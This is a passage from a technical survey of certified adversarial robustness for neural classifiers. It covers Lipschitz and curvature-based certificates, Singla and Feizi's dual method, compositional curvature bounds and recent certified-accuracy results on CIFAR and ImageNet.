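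The loss grows as more faces meet. If three faces meet at right angles, the certificate misses 48% of the corresponding cube, and with ten faces it misses 99.8%. An input at the far corner of the ten-dimensional cube is 3.2 from the boundary but has a certified radius of 1.

Another network with the same boundary might do better, so Leino's theorem covers every network with that boundary. Leino calls a certification method complete for a type of network if, for every boundary these networks can form, at least one of them has that boundary and lets the method certify every robust input. He proves that no method is complete for piecewise linear networks if the edge of its certified region on them is always made of flat pieces, because finitely many flat pieces cannot match the edge of the robust region where it is a quarter circle. This applies to the Lipschitz certificate, because the edge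 of its certified region is the set where f = Lε for the chosen radius ε, and that set is made of flat pieces when f is piecewise linear.

Other methods share this limit, including the certificate in the previous section that stops at the nearest crease. Leino proves a similar result for exact local Lipschitz constants. Complete verifiers such as GeoCert do not have this limit. For Lipschitz functions in general, however, Leino proves that the Lipschitz certificate is complete. The proof gives the predicted class a score equal to the distance to the boundary and every other class a score of zero.

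More flat pieces can approximate the curve. Leino generated two classes of points around a right-angled corner, with some points exactly at the target distance of 0.5 from the boundary, and trained MaxMin networks with one hidden layer. Although two neurons are enough to form the ideal boundary, a network with 20 neurons certified more of the points than one with two, and a network with 200 certified nearly all of them. The smaller trained networks tended to make the corner less sharp.

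The hundredfold increase is a result for one training method on one toy problem, not a minimum. Adding a single flat piece to the margin,

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2),

leaves the boundary and L unchanged and raises the worst ratio of certified to true distance from 71% to 92%. A second MaxMin layer with two neurons can do this using orthogonal weights. For corners where many faces meet, the number of pieces needed for a fixed accuracy such as 90% grows exponentially with the number of faces, although a deep network can produce many pieces from few neurons. Training also rounds the level sets only where training images need it, so test images near other corners may remain uncertified. Leino therefore recommends developing smooth activations that preserve the gradient's norm.

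### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names 1-Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading approaches for l2 perturbations. The table gives results for BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at the usual radii. "Generated" means that training also used images produced by a diffusion model.

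| Dataset | Network | Training data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Original | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | With generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | With generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | With generated | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
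| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | With generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | Original | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | With generated | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | Original | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given | not given |

The radii are small. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two-thirds of one brightness level. On ImageNet, at the larger radius of 1, a LipNeXt trained for that radius certifies 22.4% of images and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, while the earlier network LiResNet certified 14.2%.

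Progress on CIFAR-10 without extra data has been gradual. In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi (2022) had already reached 67.1% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with 79.4% clean accuracy, using a 1-Lipschitz network whose final layers they certified with a curvature bound. Since then, training on generated images has raised certified accuracy more than newer architectures have. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

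Larger networks help mainly with clean accuracy and the smallest radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, an older 1-Lipschitz network, certifies 49.0% at that radius, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. On ImageNet at 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies half a percentage point more than BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and used generated images.

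These results do not show how much accuracy is lost at corners. LipNeXt's activation is piecewise linear, but its last pooling step takes the l2 norm of each channel over the image. This can produce rounded level sets, so Leino's theorem does not strictly apply to LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues chose this step to keep the network 1-Lipschitz, not to round its level sets.

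## Certificates that use a bound on curvature

A Lipschitz certificate allows for the margin falling at its steepest possible rate from the start. The gradient at the input gives the actual rate there, so it is enough to limit how quickly that rate can grow, which a curvature bound K does. If g is the norm of the margin's gradient at the input, the slope at distance t from the input is at most g + Kt in any direction. This section takes K as given, and the next explains how to compute it.

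### The closed-form radius

Let m be the margin at the input. Adding up the largest possible slopes along a straight path of length r shows that the margin falls by at most gr + ½Kr², so

f(x + δ) ≥ m − gr − ½Kr² whenever ‖δ‖ = r.

The right-hand side starts at m, decreases as r grows and reaches zero at

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

Every perturbation shorter than r leaves the margin positive, so r is a certified radius. Entesari and colleagues prove the formula for every lp norm, with the gradient measured in the dual norm and K measured accordingly. When there are several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival.

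The same radius can be written as

r = 2m / (g + √(g² + 2Km)),

which tends to the flat distance m/g as K goes to zero. The repaired certificate by Opazo has this form too, with the loss tolerance in place of the margin. If the gradient is zero, the flat distance is infinite, but r is only √(2m/K).

The ratio of the certified radius r to the flat distance depends only on Km/g². r is 95% of the flat distance when Km/g² is 0.1, and half of it when Km/g² is 4. Doubling all the scores doubles m, g and K, so it leaves r unchanged.

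Only negative curvature can make the margin fall below its tangent plane. The formula therefore stays sound if K bounds only the size of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. For a convex margin this bound is zero, and the formula gives the flat distance again.

### Three kinds of curvature bound

If K holds only within distance R of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of R and r. A larger R allows a larger certified radius but usually raises K. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* gives an equivalent result that uses the best choice of R.

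For the tanh margin at t = 2, a local curvature bound does not improve on the global bound, K = 0.770, because the global bound already certifies a radius of 1.49 and the point of greatest curvature is only 1.34 away. At t = 3, that point is further away, and the best local bound certifies a radius of 1.87, compared with 1.60 for the global bound.

Singla and Feizi refine a local bound iteratively. They start with the global radius, bound the curvature within it, use the resulting larger radius as the next region, and repeat this five times. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits with standard training, this raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.58. But the new radius can extend beyond the region for which they computed K, in which case it is unproven.

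The derivation above compares the gradient at x + δ only with the gradient at x. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two points at the input x and can be much smaller than the global constant. The table shows the distance each constant certifies for tanh at t = 2, where the true distance is 2.

| Constant used | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
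| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 0.96 |
| Anchored Lipschitz constant | 0.582 | 1.66 |
| Global curvature bound | 0.770 | 1.49 |
| Anchored curvature bound | 0.497 | 1.83 |

### When curvature gives a larger radius than slope

To compare the two certificates, substitute the Lipschitz radius m/L into the quadratic lower bound. If the bound is still at least zero there, the curvature radius is at least as large. This happens when

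K ≤ 2L(L − g) / m.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) state in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* that, for a fixed radius r, the curvature bound on the output is the tighter one if r ≤ 2(L − g)/K.

For an input with m = 1, g = 2 and L = 5, the Lipschitz radius is 0.2. The curvature radius is 0.29 at K = 10, equals the Lipschitz radius at K = 30, and is 0.12 at K = 100.

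The curvature radius is more likely to be larger than the radius based on L when the margin is small or the gradient is well below L. It can never be larger when the gradient is as steep as L allows. A curvature bound can therefore improve the radius only a little for networks designed to keep the gradient close to that limit.

Entesari and colleagues compared the two radii on a six-layer fully connected network for CIFAR-10, trained with a penalty on K. The curvature radius was larger for every test image. The training favoured the curvature radius, because it reduced K directly and L at most indirectly.

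A user who knows both constants can take the larger radius, but there is a better option. At distance t the slope is at most g + Kt and also at most L. The first limit is lower until t = (L − g)/K, and the second is lower from there on. If the combined bound is still positive at that distance, the certified radius is

m/L + (L − g)² / (2KL).

In the example with K = 30, where each certificate alone gives 0.2, this formula gives 0.23. For tanh at t = 2 with the global constants, it gives about 2% more than the curvature bound alone.

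### Attack certificates

A curvature bound also limits how far the margin can stay above its tangent plane. After a step of length r in the direction opposite to the gradient, the margin is at most

m − gr + ½Kr².

If this expression reaches zero, the margin must have reached zero too. The first length at which it does so is

r = (g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K.

The attack certificate is an upper bound on the true distance. It also specifies the perturbation, so no search is necessary. If there are several rival classes, the shortest attack certificate applies.

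The expression reaches its minimum, m − g²/(2K), at r = g/K. If 2Km is greater than g², the minimum is positive and there is no attack certificate. The boundary may still be close, but the curvature bound K allows the margin to level off before reaching zero. The tanh margin at t = 2 has no attack certificate, since g² is 0.005 and 2Km is 1.48.

The table gives both bounds for m = 1 and g = 2, where the flat distance is 0.5.

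| K | Certified radius | Attack certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.366 | none |
| 30 | 0.200 | none |

With K = 1, the true distance is between 0.449 and 0.586. The largest K that gives an upper bound here is 2. For any m and g, the certified radius at the largest such K is 0.83 times the flat distance, and the attack certificate is 2 times the flat distance. Any input that has an attack certificate therefore has a true distance between 0.83 and 2 times its flat distance.

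Entesari and colleagues used both certificates on a six-layer network with 56.19% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At a radius of 36/255, the network had a certified accuracy of 47.16%. Attack certificates existed for 808 images, and 645 of these had a length of at most 36/255. Subtracting these 6.45 percentage points from the clean accuracy puts the true robust accuracy at that radius between 47.16% and 49.74%, with 258 images undecided.

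Projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary gradient-based attack, lowered accuracy to 48.46%, a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than the attack certificates gave. A successful attack is just as conclusive as an attack certificate, but the certificate needs only one gradient per rival class.

Attack certificates also tend to be available only for inputs close to the boundary. One 1-Lipschitz network classified about 5,000 test images correctly, but only about 150 of them had an attack certificate, and all of these certificates had lengths below 0.07.

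### The dual method

The closed form uses the network's margin and gradient only at the input. The Curvature-based Robustness Certificate (CRC), by Singla and Feizi, also evaluates the network at other points and can sometimes find the exact distance to the decision boundary.

Let D be the true distance from x to the boundary. Finding D means minimising ½‖y − x‖² over all points y with f(y) = 0. The method replaces this constraint with a multiplier η and minimises the Lagrangian over all y:

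d(η) = minimum over y of [½‖y − x‖² + η f(y)].

At the nearest boundary point, f is zero and the Lagrangian equals ½D². The Lagrangian's minimum over all points, d(η), is therefore at most ½D² for every η. Whenever d(η) is positive, √(2d(η)) is a sound radius.

This argument requires the global minimum over y. A local minimum might be higher and give a radius that is too large. The curvature bound solves this problem by making the Lagrangian convex, so that any local minimum is global. The Lagrangian's Hessian is I + ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H the Hessian of the margin. If all eigenvalues of H lie between −a and b, with a and b positive, then I + ηH has no negative eigenvalues for

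−1/b ≤ η ≤ 1/a.

*Fantastic Four* (2019) restates the method with the two endpoints excluded, which makes the Lagrangian strictly convex and its minimum unique.

For a correctly classified input, negative multipliers η are useless because the Lagrangian at y = x is ηm, which is then negative. The dual method therefore needs only multipliers from 0 to 1/a, so, like the closed form, it depends only on the limit on negative curvature. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi set both a and b to K.

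The algorithm searches for the best multiplier by bisection:

1. Start with η in the middle of the allowed range and y at the input.
2. Move y towards the minimum of the Lagrangian with up to 20 gradient steps. Each step replaces y with (x − η∇f(y) + |η|K y) / (1 + |η|K).
3. If f(y) is positive, y has not reached the boundary, so increase η. Otherwise decrease it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 30 values of η.

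### The test for an exact radius

If the final point y lies on the decision boundary, it is a nearest boundary point to x, and its distance from x is the true distance D to the boundary. Since f(y) = 0, the dual value is ½‖y − x‖². No dual value exceeds ½D², so ‖y − x‖ ≤ D. Since y is on the boundary, ‖y − x‖ ≥ D as well, so the two are equal. Checking whether y lies on the boundary takes one evaluation of the margin.

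We can also work out when the test succeeds. At the nearest boundary point z, the Lagrangian's gradient is zero only if η = D/‖∇f(z)‖. This multiplier must not exceed 1/a, so the condition is

D ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖ / a.

The method is therefore exact for inputs close enough to the boundary, and a smaller curvature bound extends this range. For tanh, the slope at the boundary is 1 and the curvature bound a is 0.770, so the radius is exact up to a distance of 1.30. For the input t = 1, the dual method returns exactly 1, while the closed form gives 0.96 and the flat distance is 1.81.

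At t = 2 the test fails. The multiplier reaches its limit of 1.30, and the minimum is at y = 1.886, still far from the boundary. The dual value there is 1.247, which proves a radius of √(2 × 1.247) = 1.58. Singla and Feizi define the CRC as the distance from x to y, which is only 0.114. That radius is sound but omits the term ηf(y), which makes up most of the dual value. Implementations should instead report √(2d(η)), which equals the CRC when the test succeeds.

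The same idea works for a fixed radius ρ. The method looks for the lowest margin in the ball of radius ρ, and the result is exact if the solution lies on the ball's surface. The sign of the margin at that point then determines whether the input is robust at radius ρ.

Singla and Feizi measured how often each version was exact on MNIST, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. "Penalty" is the weight on K in the training loss.

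| Layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Exact distance | Exact lowest margin within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 98.77% | 2.24% | 5.05% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 44.17% | 100% |
| 3 | none | 98.52% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 22.59% | 100% |
| 4 | none | 98.22% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 19.53% | 100% |

The method almost never found the exact distance without the penalty. With the penalty, the fixed-radius version gave an exact answer for every image at a radius of 0.5, even on the four-layer network. The distance version succeeded less often because many images are further from the boundary than the condition allows.

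These results certify the input only against the runner-up class, and another class's boundary may be nearer. Singla and Feizi found a larger average radius for a random rival class than for the runner-up (2.00 against 1.55 on one two-layer network), but individual inputs may be exceptions. Their certified accuracy at a given radius is therefore an upper limit on what the same method would certify against all nine rivals.

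### Cost and tightness

The closed form needs one gradient per rival class, while the dual method needs up to 600, from 20 steps for each of 30 multipliers. On a CPU, the dual method took about 0.2 seconds per image for two-layer networks, 0.5 for three layers and 0.8 for four, with images processed in batches and one rival class per image. The dual method works only in the l2 norm. Entesari and colleagues point out that their formula is differentiable, so training can reward a large certified radius directly.

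The best dual value gives a radius √(2d(η)) at least as large as the closed-form radius for the same K. The true margin is at least as high as the quadratic lower bound everywhere, so its dual function is at least as high for every η ≥ 0. For the quadratic bound, the best dual value is half the square of the closed-form radius. The guarantee does not extend to the CRC as defined, for which the 0.114 for tanh is a counterexample.

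The closed form involves no iteration, but the dual method gives a valid lower bound only at the minimum over y. Stopping early makes the computed value of d(η) too large. If η is below 1/a, a user can correct for this by subtracting ‖v‖² / (2(1 − ηa)), where v is the remaining gradient of the Lagrangian. Singla and Feizi (2022) use the simpler safeguard of setting the radius to zero unless the remaining gradient is at most 0.000001.

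Neither method can compensate for a very large K. Singla and Feizi compared the CRC with CROWN, a certificate that bounds each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. The table gives average radii over 150 MNIST images for sigmoid networks with standard training.

| Layers | CROWN | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.0045 |

The proven curvature bound grows much faster with depth than the curvature itself. The CRC's definition probably also contributes to the decline, because for large K the distance to y shrinks roughly as 1/K, while √(2d(η)) shrinks only as 1/√K. With a curvature penalty of 0.01, the four-layer CRC rose to 1.05, compared with 0.41 for CROWN.

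Another way to keep K small is to apply the curvature certificate only to a shallow part of the network. Singla and Feizi did this in their 2022 network from the previous section, which passes the output of a 1-Lipschitz convolutional part to a small softplus network with one hidden layer. The dual method certifies a radius for the small network in feature space, and the same radius holds for the image because the convolutional part is 1-Lipschitz.

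At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 percentage points higher than with the best earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, which ended in a linear layer. At 108/255, it rose from 31.5% to 38.6%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 34.5% to 39.3% at a radius of 36/255. New pooling layers account for part of these gains.

Solving a separate problem for each rival class took too much computation on CIFAR-100, so the certificate there covers only the ten highest-scoring classes. The closed form could cover the other 90 by computing one gradient for each, and the dual method would then be needed only for rival classes whose closed-form radius is too small.

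## Computing a curvature bound for a whole network

The certificates in the previous section take the curvature bound K as given. For a single tanh neuron, K is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, 0.770. A network combines thousands of neurons, whose curvatures can add up, cancel out or grow as they pass through later layers. Computing K for the whole network requires an upper bound on their combined effect that holds at every input.

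### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Each hidden layer computes z = Wa + b from the previous layer's outputs a, then applies the activation σ to every entry of z. For a network with L layers of this kind, Singla and Feizi derive an exact formula for the margin's Hessian:

H = Σ Bₖᵀ diag(Fₖ ⊙ σ″(zₖ)) Bₖ, summed over the hidden layers k = 1, …, L − 1.

Bₖ is the Jacobian of zₖ with respect to the input, Fₖ is the gradient of the margin with respect to layer k's outputs, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula is easier to read along a single direction v of length 1, where it becomes a sum over hidden neurons:

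vᵀHv = Σ Fⱼ σ″(zⱼ) (∇zⱼ·v)².

Each neuron contributes the second derivative of its activation function, multiplied by the effect of its output on the margin and by the square of the rate at which its input changes along v.

This is the Hessian at one input. To get a bound for all inputs, we have to replace every factor that depends on the input with a limit on it. For common activations, the limits are:

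| Activation | Largest slope, g | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Softplus (α = 1) | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| ELU (α = 1) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| GELU | 1.13 | −0.11 to 0.80 |

### Two-layer networks

With one hidden layer, B is the weight matrix W, and the effect of neuron j on the margin is a fixed output weight cⱼ (the correct class's weight minus the rival's). Only σ″ depends on the input:

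H = Σ cⱼ σ″(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ, where wⱼ is row j of W.

Replacing each cⱼσ″(zⱼ) in the Hessian with its largest possible value gives a matrix P, and replacing each with its smallest possible value gives a matrix N. At every input, the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between the smallest eigenvalue of N and the largest eigenvalue of P.

Take the margin

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(2x₁) − 3σ(x₁ + x₂) + a constant.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, the rows of W are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and −3. For tanh, P is 0.770 times the matrix with rows (7, 3) and (3, 3), and N = −P. The curvature bound K is the largest eigenvalue of P, which is 6.62. With softplus, the first neuron can add only positive curvature and the second only negative, so all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between −1.5 and 1. A certificate needs only the limit on negative curvature, which is 1.5.

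The tanh bound is exact here because the two rows of W are linearly independent, so some input puts both neurons at their points of greatest curvature at once. Singla and Feizi's networks have 1,024 hidden neurons but only 784 input pixels, so the neurons' values depend on each other and the bound can be loose.

### A recursive bound for deeper networks

In a deeper network, B and F also change with the input. Singla and Feizi bound their sizes layer by layer:

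K = h Σ rₖ² sₖ, summed over the hidden layers.

Here h is the largest absolute value of σ″. The number rₖ is an upper bound on the norm of Bₖ, computed from spectral norms by r₁ = ‖W₁‖ and rₖ = g‖Wₖ‖rₖ₋₁. The number sₖ bounds the effect that any one neuron in layer k can have on the margin. It is the largest entry in the product of the absolute values of the output weights, the absolute values of all the weight matrices after layer k, and a factor of g for each activation in between.

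The calculation uses only the weights, so K is the same for every input. A ten-class network needs 45 values of K in total, one for each pair of classes. As with a Lipschitz certificate, the spectral norms must be proven upper bounds, not estimates from power iteration.

For the two-neuron tanh example, this formula gives 12.1, almost twice the exact value, because it uses the larger output weight for both neurons.

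### Bounding a composition from its parts

Entesari and colleagues start from a rule for any two functions with bounded slope and curvature. Let q be the inner function and p the outer one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the composition at x is Dp(q(x)) Dq(x). Its change between x and y is

Dp(q(x)) [Dq(x) − Dq(y)] + [Dp(q(x)) − Dp(q(y))] Dq(y).

The first term is at most L_p K_q ‖x − y‖. In the second, q(x) and q(y) are at most L_q‖x − y‖ apart, so the bracket is at most K_p L_q‖x − y‖, and Dq(y) contributes another factor of L_q. Therefore

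K of the composition ≤ L_p K_q + K_p L_q².

When two functions are composed, the curvature of the result is at most the outer function's slope limit times the inner function's curvature limit, plus the outer function's curvature limit times the square of the inner function's slope limit. Applying this rule one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network. Each step needs the slope and curvature limits of the new layer and a Lipschitz constant for the layers before it.

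Entesari and colleagues bound that Lipschitz constant with a method called LipLT instead of a product of norms. LipLT splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For tanh, whose slope is between 0 and 1, the linear part is z/2 and the remainder has a slope between −½ and ½. LipLT multiplies the linear parts of successive layers as matrices before taking norms, so stretching in one layer can cancel shrinking in another. For the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's stretching, with tanh between them, LipLT lowers the bound from 4 to 2.5, though the true constant is 1.

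A layer Gσ(Wx) has curvature of at most h‖G‖‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W. In the two-neuron example, this gives 11.1. A sharper version for the l2 norm flattens the Jacobian into a vector and bounds that vector's Lipschitz constant, which gives 7.9. The special two-layer bound is tighter still, at 6.62.

The compositional method covers more networks than the earlier recursion:

- A residual layer adds a shortcut Hx to its output (H here is a weight matrix). The shortcut is linear, so it adds nothing to the layer's own curvature, though it can increase the slope.
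- Convolutions need only their norms and row lengths. The earlier recursion would have to write each convolution out as a full matrix, which Entesari and colleagues consider computationally prohibitive.
- The rule holds for any lp norm.
- The slope of the activation must not jump, but the second derivative may be undefined at some points.

Their example of the last case is ELU, which equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z. The example is correct only for α = 1. For any other α, the slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so ELU, like ReLU, has no finite K.

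To compare the two bounds, Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network on MNIST with a curvature penalty and put both values of K into Singla and Feizi's certificate. The compositional bound gave larger radii, but Entesari and colleagues show the gains only in plots.

### Fixing one of the two points

The composition rule also has a version for anchored constants, which fix one of the two points at the input x:

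K(x) of the composition ≤ L_p K_q(x) + K_p(q(x)) L_q(x) ‖Dq(x)‖.

The actual slope of q at x replaces one factor of L_q, and anchored constants replace all the others except L_p, which stays global because the perturbed input can be anywhere.

The anchored rule can give a much smaller bound where neurons are saturated. For tanh(tanh(t)), the ordinary rule gives K = 1.54, while the anchored rule at t = 2 gives 0.53, and the exact anchored value is 0.50. Entesari and colleagues found much smaller constants on MNIST networks of several depths when they averaged the anchored bounds over the test images.

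Anchored constants have to be recomputed for every input. For a tanh neuron, the anchored Lipschitz constant is the slope of the line that passes through the neuron's current point and is tangent to the curve elsewhere. This slope has no closed form, so Entesari and colleagues compute it in advance on a grid and look up the values. The lookup must round upwards for the bound to be sound. Anchored constants can be used only in the closed-form radius, because the dual method needs a bound on the Hessian at every point it might visit, which they do not provide.

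### How looseness grows with depth

Both rules assume that every neuron has its greatest slope and its greatest curvature at the same input, which is impossible for tanh. The slope of tanh is 1 only at zero, where its second derivative is zero, and the slope is 2/3 where the second derivative peaks. For two tanh functions in a row, the rules give a curvature bound of 1.54, but the true maximum is 1.04. For ten, the bound is 7.7 and the true maximum is about 2.2.

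Weight matrices make this much worse, because every additional layer multiplies the last term of Singla and Feizi's sum by the square of g‖W‖, even if no input direction is stretched that much by every layer. The table compares their bound with the largest curvature they measured at MNIST test images, for networks trained without a curvature penalty. Both figures are averages over pairs of classes.

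| Activation | Layers | Proven bound | Largest measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 72 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 3,295 | 19 | 171 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 343,582 | 87 | 3,949 |
| tanh | 2 | 108 | 12.8 | 8 |
| tanh | 3 | 17,768 | 134 | 133 |
| tanh | 4 | 37 million | 914 | 41,000 |

The measurements cover only the test images, so the true maximum may be higher and the bound tighter than these ratios suggest. One plot's caption gives a ratio of 15,418 for a four-layer network, which does not match the table. With either figure, the bound gets looser as depth increases. Between two and four layers, the measured curvature of the sigmoid networks grew twelvefold, while the bound grew almost 5,000-fold.

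For large K, the closed-form radius shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so a bound that is 3,949 times too large can make the radius up to 63 times too small. This looseness helps explain why, on sigmoid networks with standard training, the CRC's average radius fell from 0.485 with two layers to 0.0045 with four. The share of test images certified at radius 0.5 fell from 54.2% to zero with the third layer. The same decline occurred with tanh and on CIFAR-10:

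| Layers | CROWN, MNIST tanh | CRC, MNIST tanh | CROWN, CIFAR-10 sigmoid | CRC, CIFAR-10 sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.400 | 0.372 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.0003 | 0.193 | 0.0019 |

CROWN loses less with depth because it works locally. It calculates the range of each neuron over the ball being certified, and the two lines that enclose the activation move closer together as the ball shrinks, whereas a global curvature bound K is the same for every ball. For networks not trained for low curvature, a global bound is therefore worth trying with one hidden layer, but a linear method such as CROWN is the better choice with more than one.

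### Local curvature bounds

A curvature bound can use the same local information. Within distance R of the input, the pre-activation of first-layer neuron j changes by at most R‖wⱼ‖, which limits the part of the activation curve it can reach. In the two-neuron tanh example, both neurons are almost saturated at the input (2, 1), so all eigenvalues of the Hessian within distance 0.5 lie between −0.07 and 0.47, compared with a global range of −6.62 to 6.62.

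Real two-layer networks gained less from local bounds. On one MNIST sigmoid network, the bounds raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.58 and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54.2% to 58.1%. For a network trained with a curvature penalty of 0.01, the average radius rose only from 1.57 to 1.60.

Singla and Feizi also tried to extend local bounds to deeper networks by taking the largest slope and second derivative that any neuron in any layer could reach near the input. This gave no significant improvement, probably because a single unsaturated neuron anywhere returns these maxima to their global values, and a network with thousands of neurons almost always has one.

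In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024), Sharifi and Fazlyab instead compute local bounds for the network's parts. They develop a local version of LipLT, which bounds the Lipschitz constant near a given input, and use it repeatedly inside a similar calculation for the Hessian. This gives an explicit formula that can also be differentiated during training. They designed the method for reachability analysis, which bounds the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs, and combined it with branch and bound. Entesari and Fazlyab later used the method as the baseline in a test on a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. That network is much smaller than an image classifier, so the test is weak evidence of how tight the bound would be on one.

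### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the slope factors in the composition rule are at most 1, so K is at most the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds. With orthogonal weight matrices, each hidden layer adds at most h to the curvature of a score and at most √2·h to the curvature of the margin between two scores. A four-layer tanh network of this kind has K ≤ 3.3, compared with 37 million for the unconstrained four-layer tanh network above.

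*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves a closed-form bound for a wider family of layers, those of the form Uσ(Wx + b). This family includes sandwich layers, which place the activation between two jointly constrained matrices. For sandwich layers with equal scaling, the bound again grows in proportion to depth. The paper uses the bound to verify Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system stays stable, but does not test it on classifiers.

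Wei and colleagues tested curvature bounds on random tanh networks with two inputs, 16 neurons per hidden layer and two to five layers. Singla and Feizi's bound on ordinary networks grew much faster than Wei and colleagues' bound on orthogonal ones. This supports building the Lipschitz limit into the network before computing K, but because the two kinds of network differ, it does not show which formula is tighter on the same weights.

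These results apply to few existing 1-Lipschitz classifiers, because most have piecewise linear activations. Replacing those activations with tanh would give a finite K, but tanh shrinks differences between inputs, which reduces the margins that a Lipschitz certificate depends on.

### A quadratic bound for two-layer ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no finite K, but a quadratic function can still bound its margin from below. Singla and Feizi do this for networks with one hidden layer. Within a ball of radius ρ, each neuron's value z lies between two known limits, d and u. If d is negative and u is positive, the neuron may switch, and they replace its ReLU with a parabola: one that lies below the ReLU if the neuron's output weight is positive, and one that lies above it if the weight is negative. For example, if |d| is at least u, the upper parabola is

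u (z − d)² / (u − d)².

The bound on each neuron equals the ReLU at both limits and lies above it in between. Summing over all the neurons gives a quadratic function of the input that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. Finding the nearest point where this function is zero is a non-convex problem, but the S-procedure solves it exactly and efficiently. If that point is at least ρ away, ρ is a certified radius, and a search over ρ finds the largest such radius.

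The two-neuron ReLU network from the section on exact certificates has a true distance of 1.70. The quadratic bound certifies 1.62, compared with 1 from the nearest crease and 0.73 from the Lipschitz constant. It certifies the radius 1.6 without splitting the ball, which the convex hull of the ReLU could not do.

The method as printed in the paper has two errors that an implementation should correct. The search raises ρ when it should lower it, and lowers it when it should raise it. The paper also replaces the lower parabola with zero when 2|d| ≤ u, although zero is the closer fit when 2u ≤ |d|. The second error makes the radius smaller but still sound.

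On a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the method gave an average radius of 0.592 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.501 for the version of CROWN adapted to ReLU. It took 2.3 seconds per image while CROWN took 0.14, though the two implementations handled images differently. The method does not extend directly to a second hidden layer, because applying a parabola to a quadratic function gives a polynomial of degree four.

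### Networks without a usable bound

Deep networks with ReLU or max-pooling have no finite K, because both operations create creases. Deep networks with smooth activations do have a finite K, but with standard training it is too large to be useful. Entesari and colleagues could not certify any CIFAR-10 test image at radius 36/255 for either an eight-layer convolutional network with 80.0% clean accuracy or a six-layer fully connected network with 61.9%. In their experiments, the curvature bounds became useful only after training designed to lower them, and the networks had at most about four million parameters.

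Transformers often use GELU, which is smooth and poses no difficulty. The obstacle is attention, which replaces each token (a vector representing one piece of the input) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the layered Hessian formula does not apply. Standard dot-product attention also has no global curvature bound. Take three one-dimensional tokens, R, −R and x, that serve directly as queries, keys and values. For large R, the output for x has a slope of about 2R²/3 at x = 0, and the slope falls to less than a tenth of that by x = 3/R, so the curvature grows as R³.

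The curvature of attention is finite on a bounded set of tokens. The composition rule works for any block with proven bounds on its slope and curvature, so it could include attention given such bounds for the range of tokens that can occur. None of the curvature bounds described here covers attention, and the growth with R³ suggests that bounds for it would be large unless the tokens stay small.

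## Adding the Hessian and subdividing the input region

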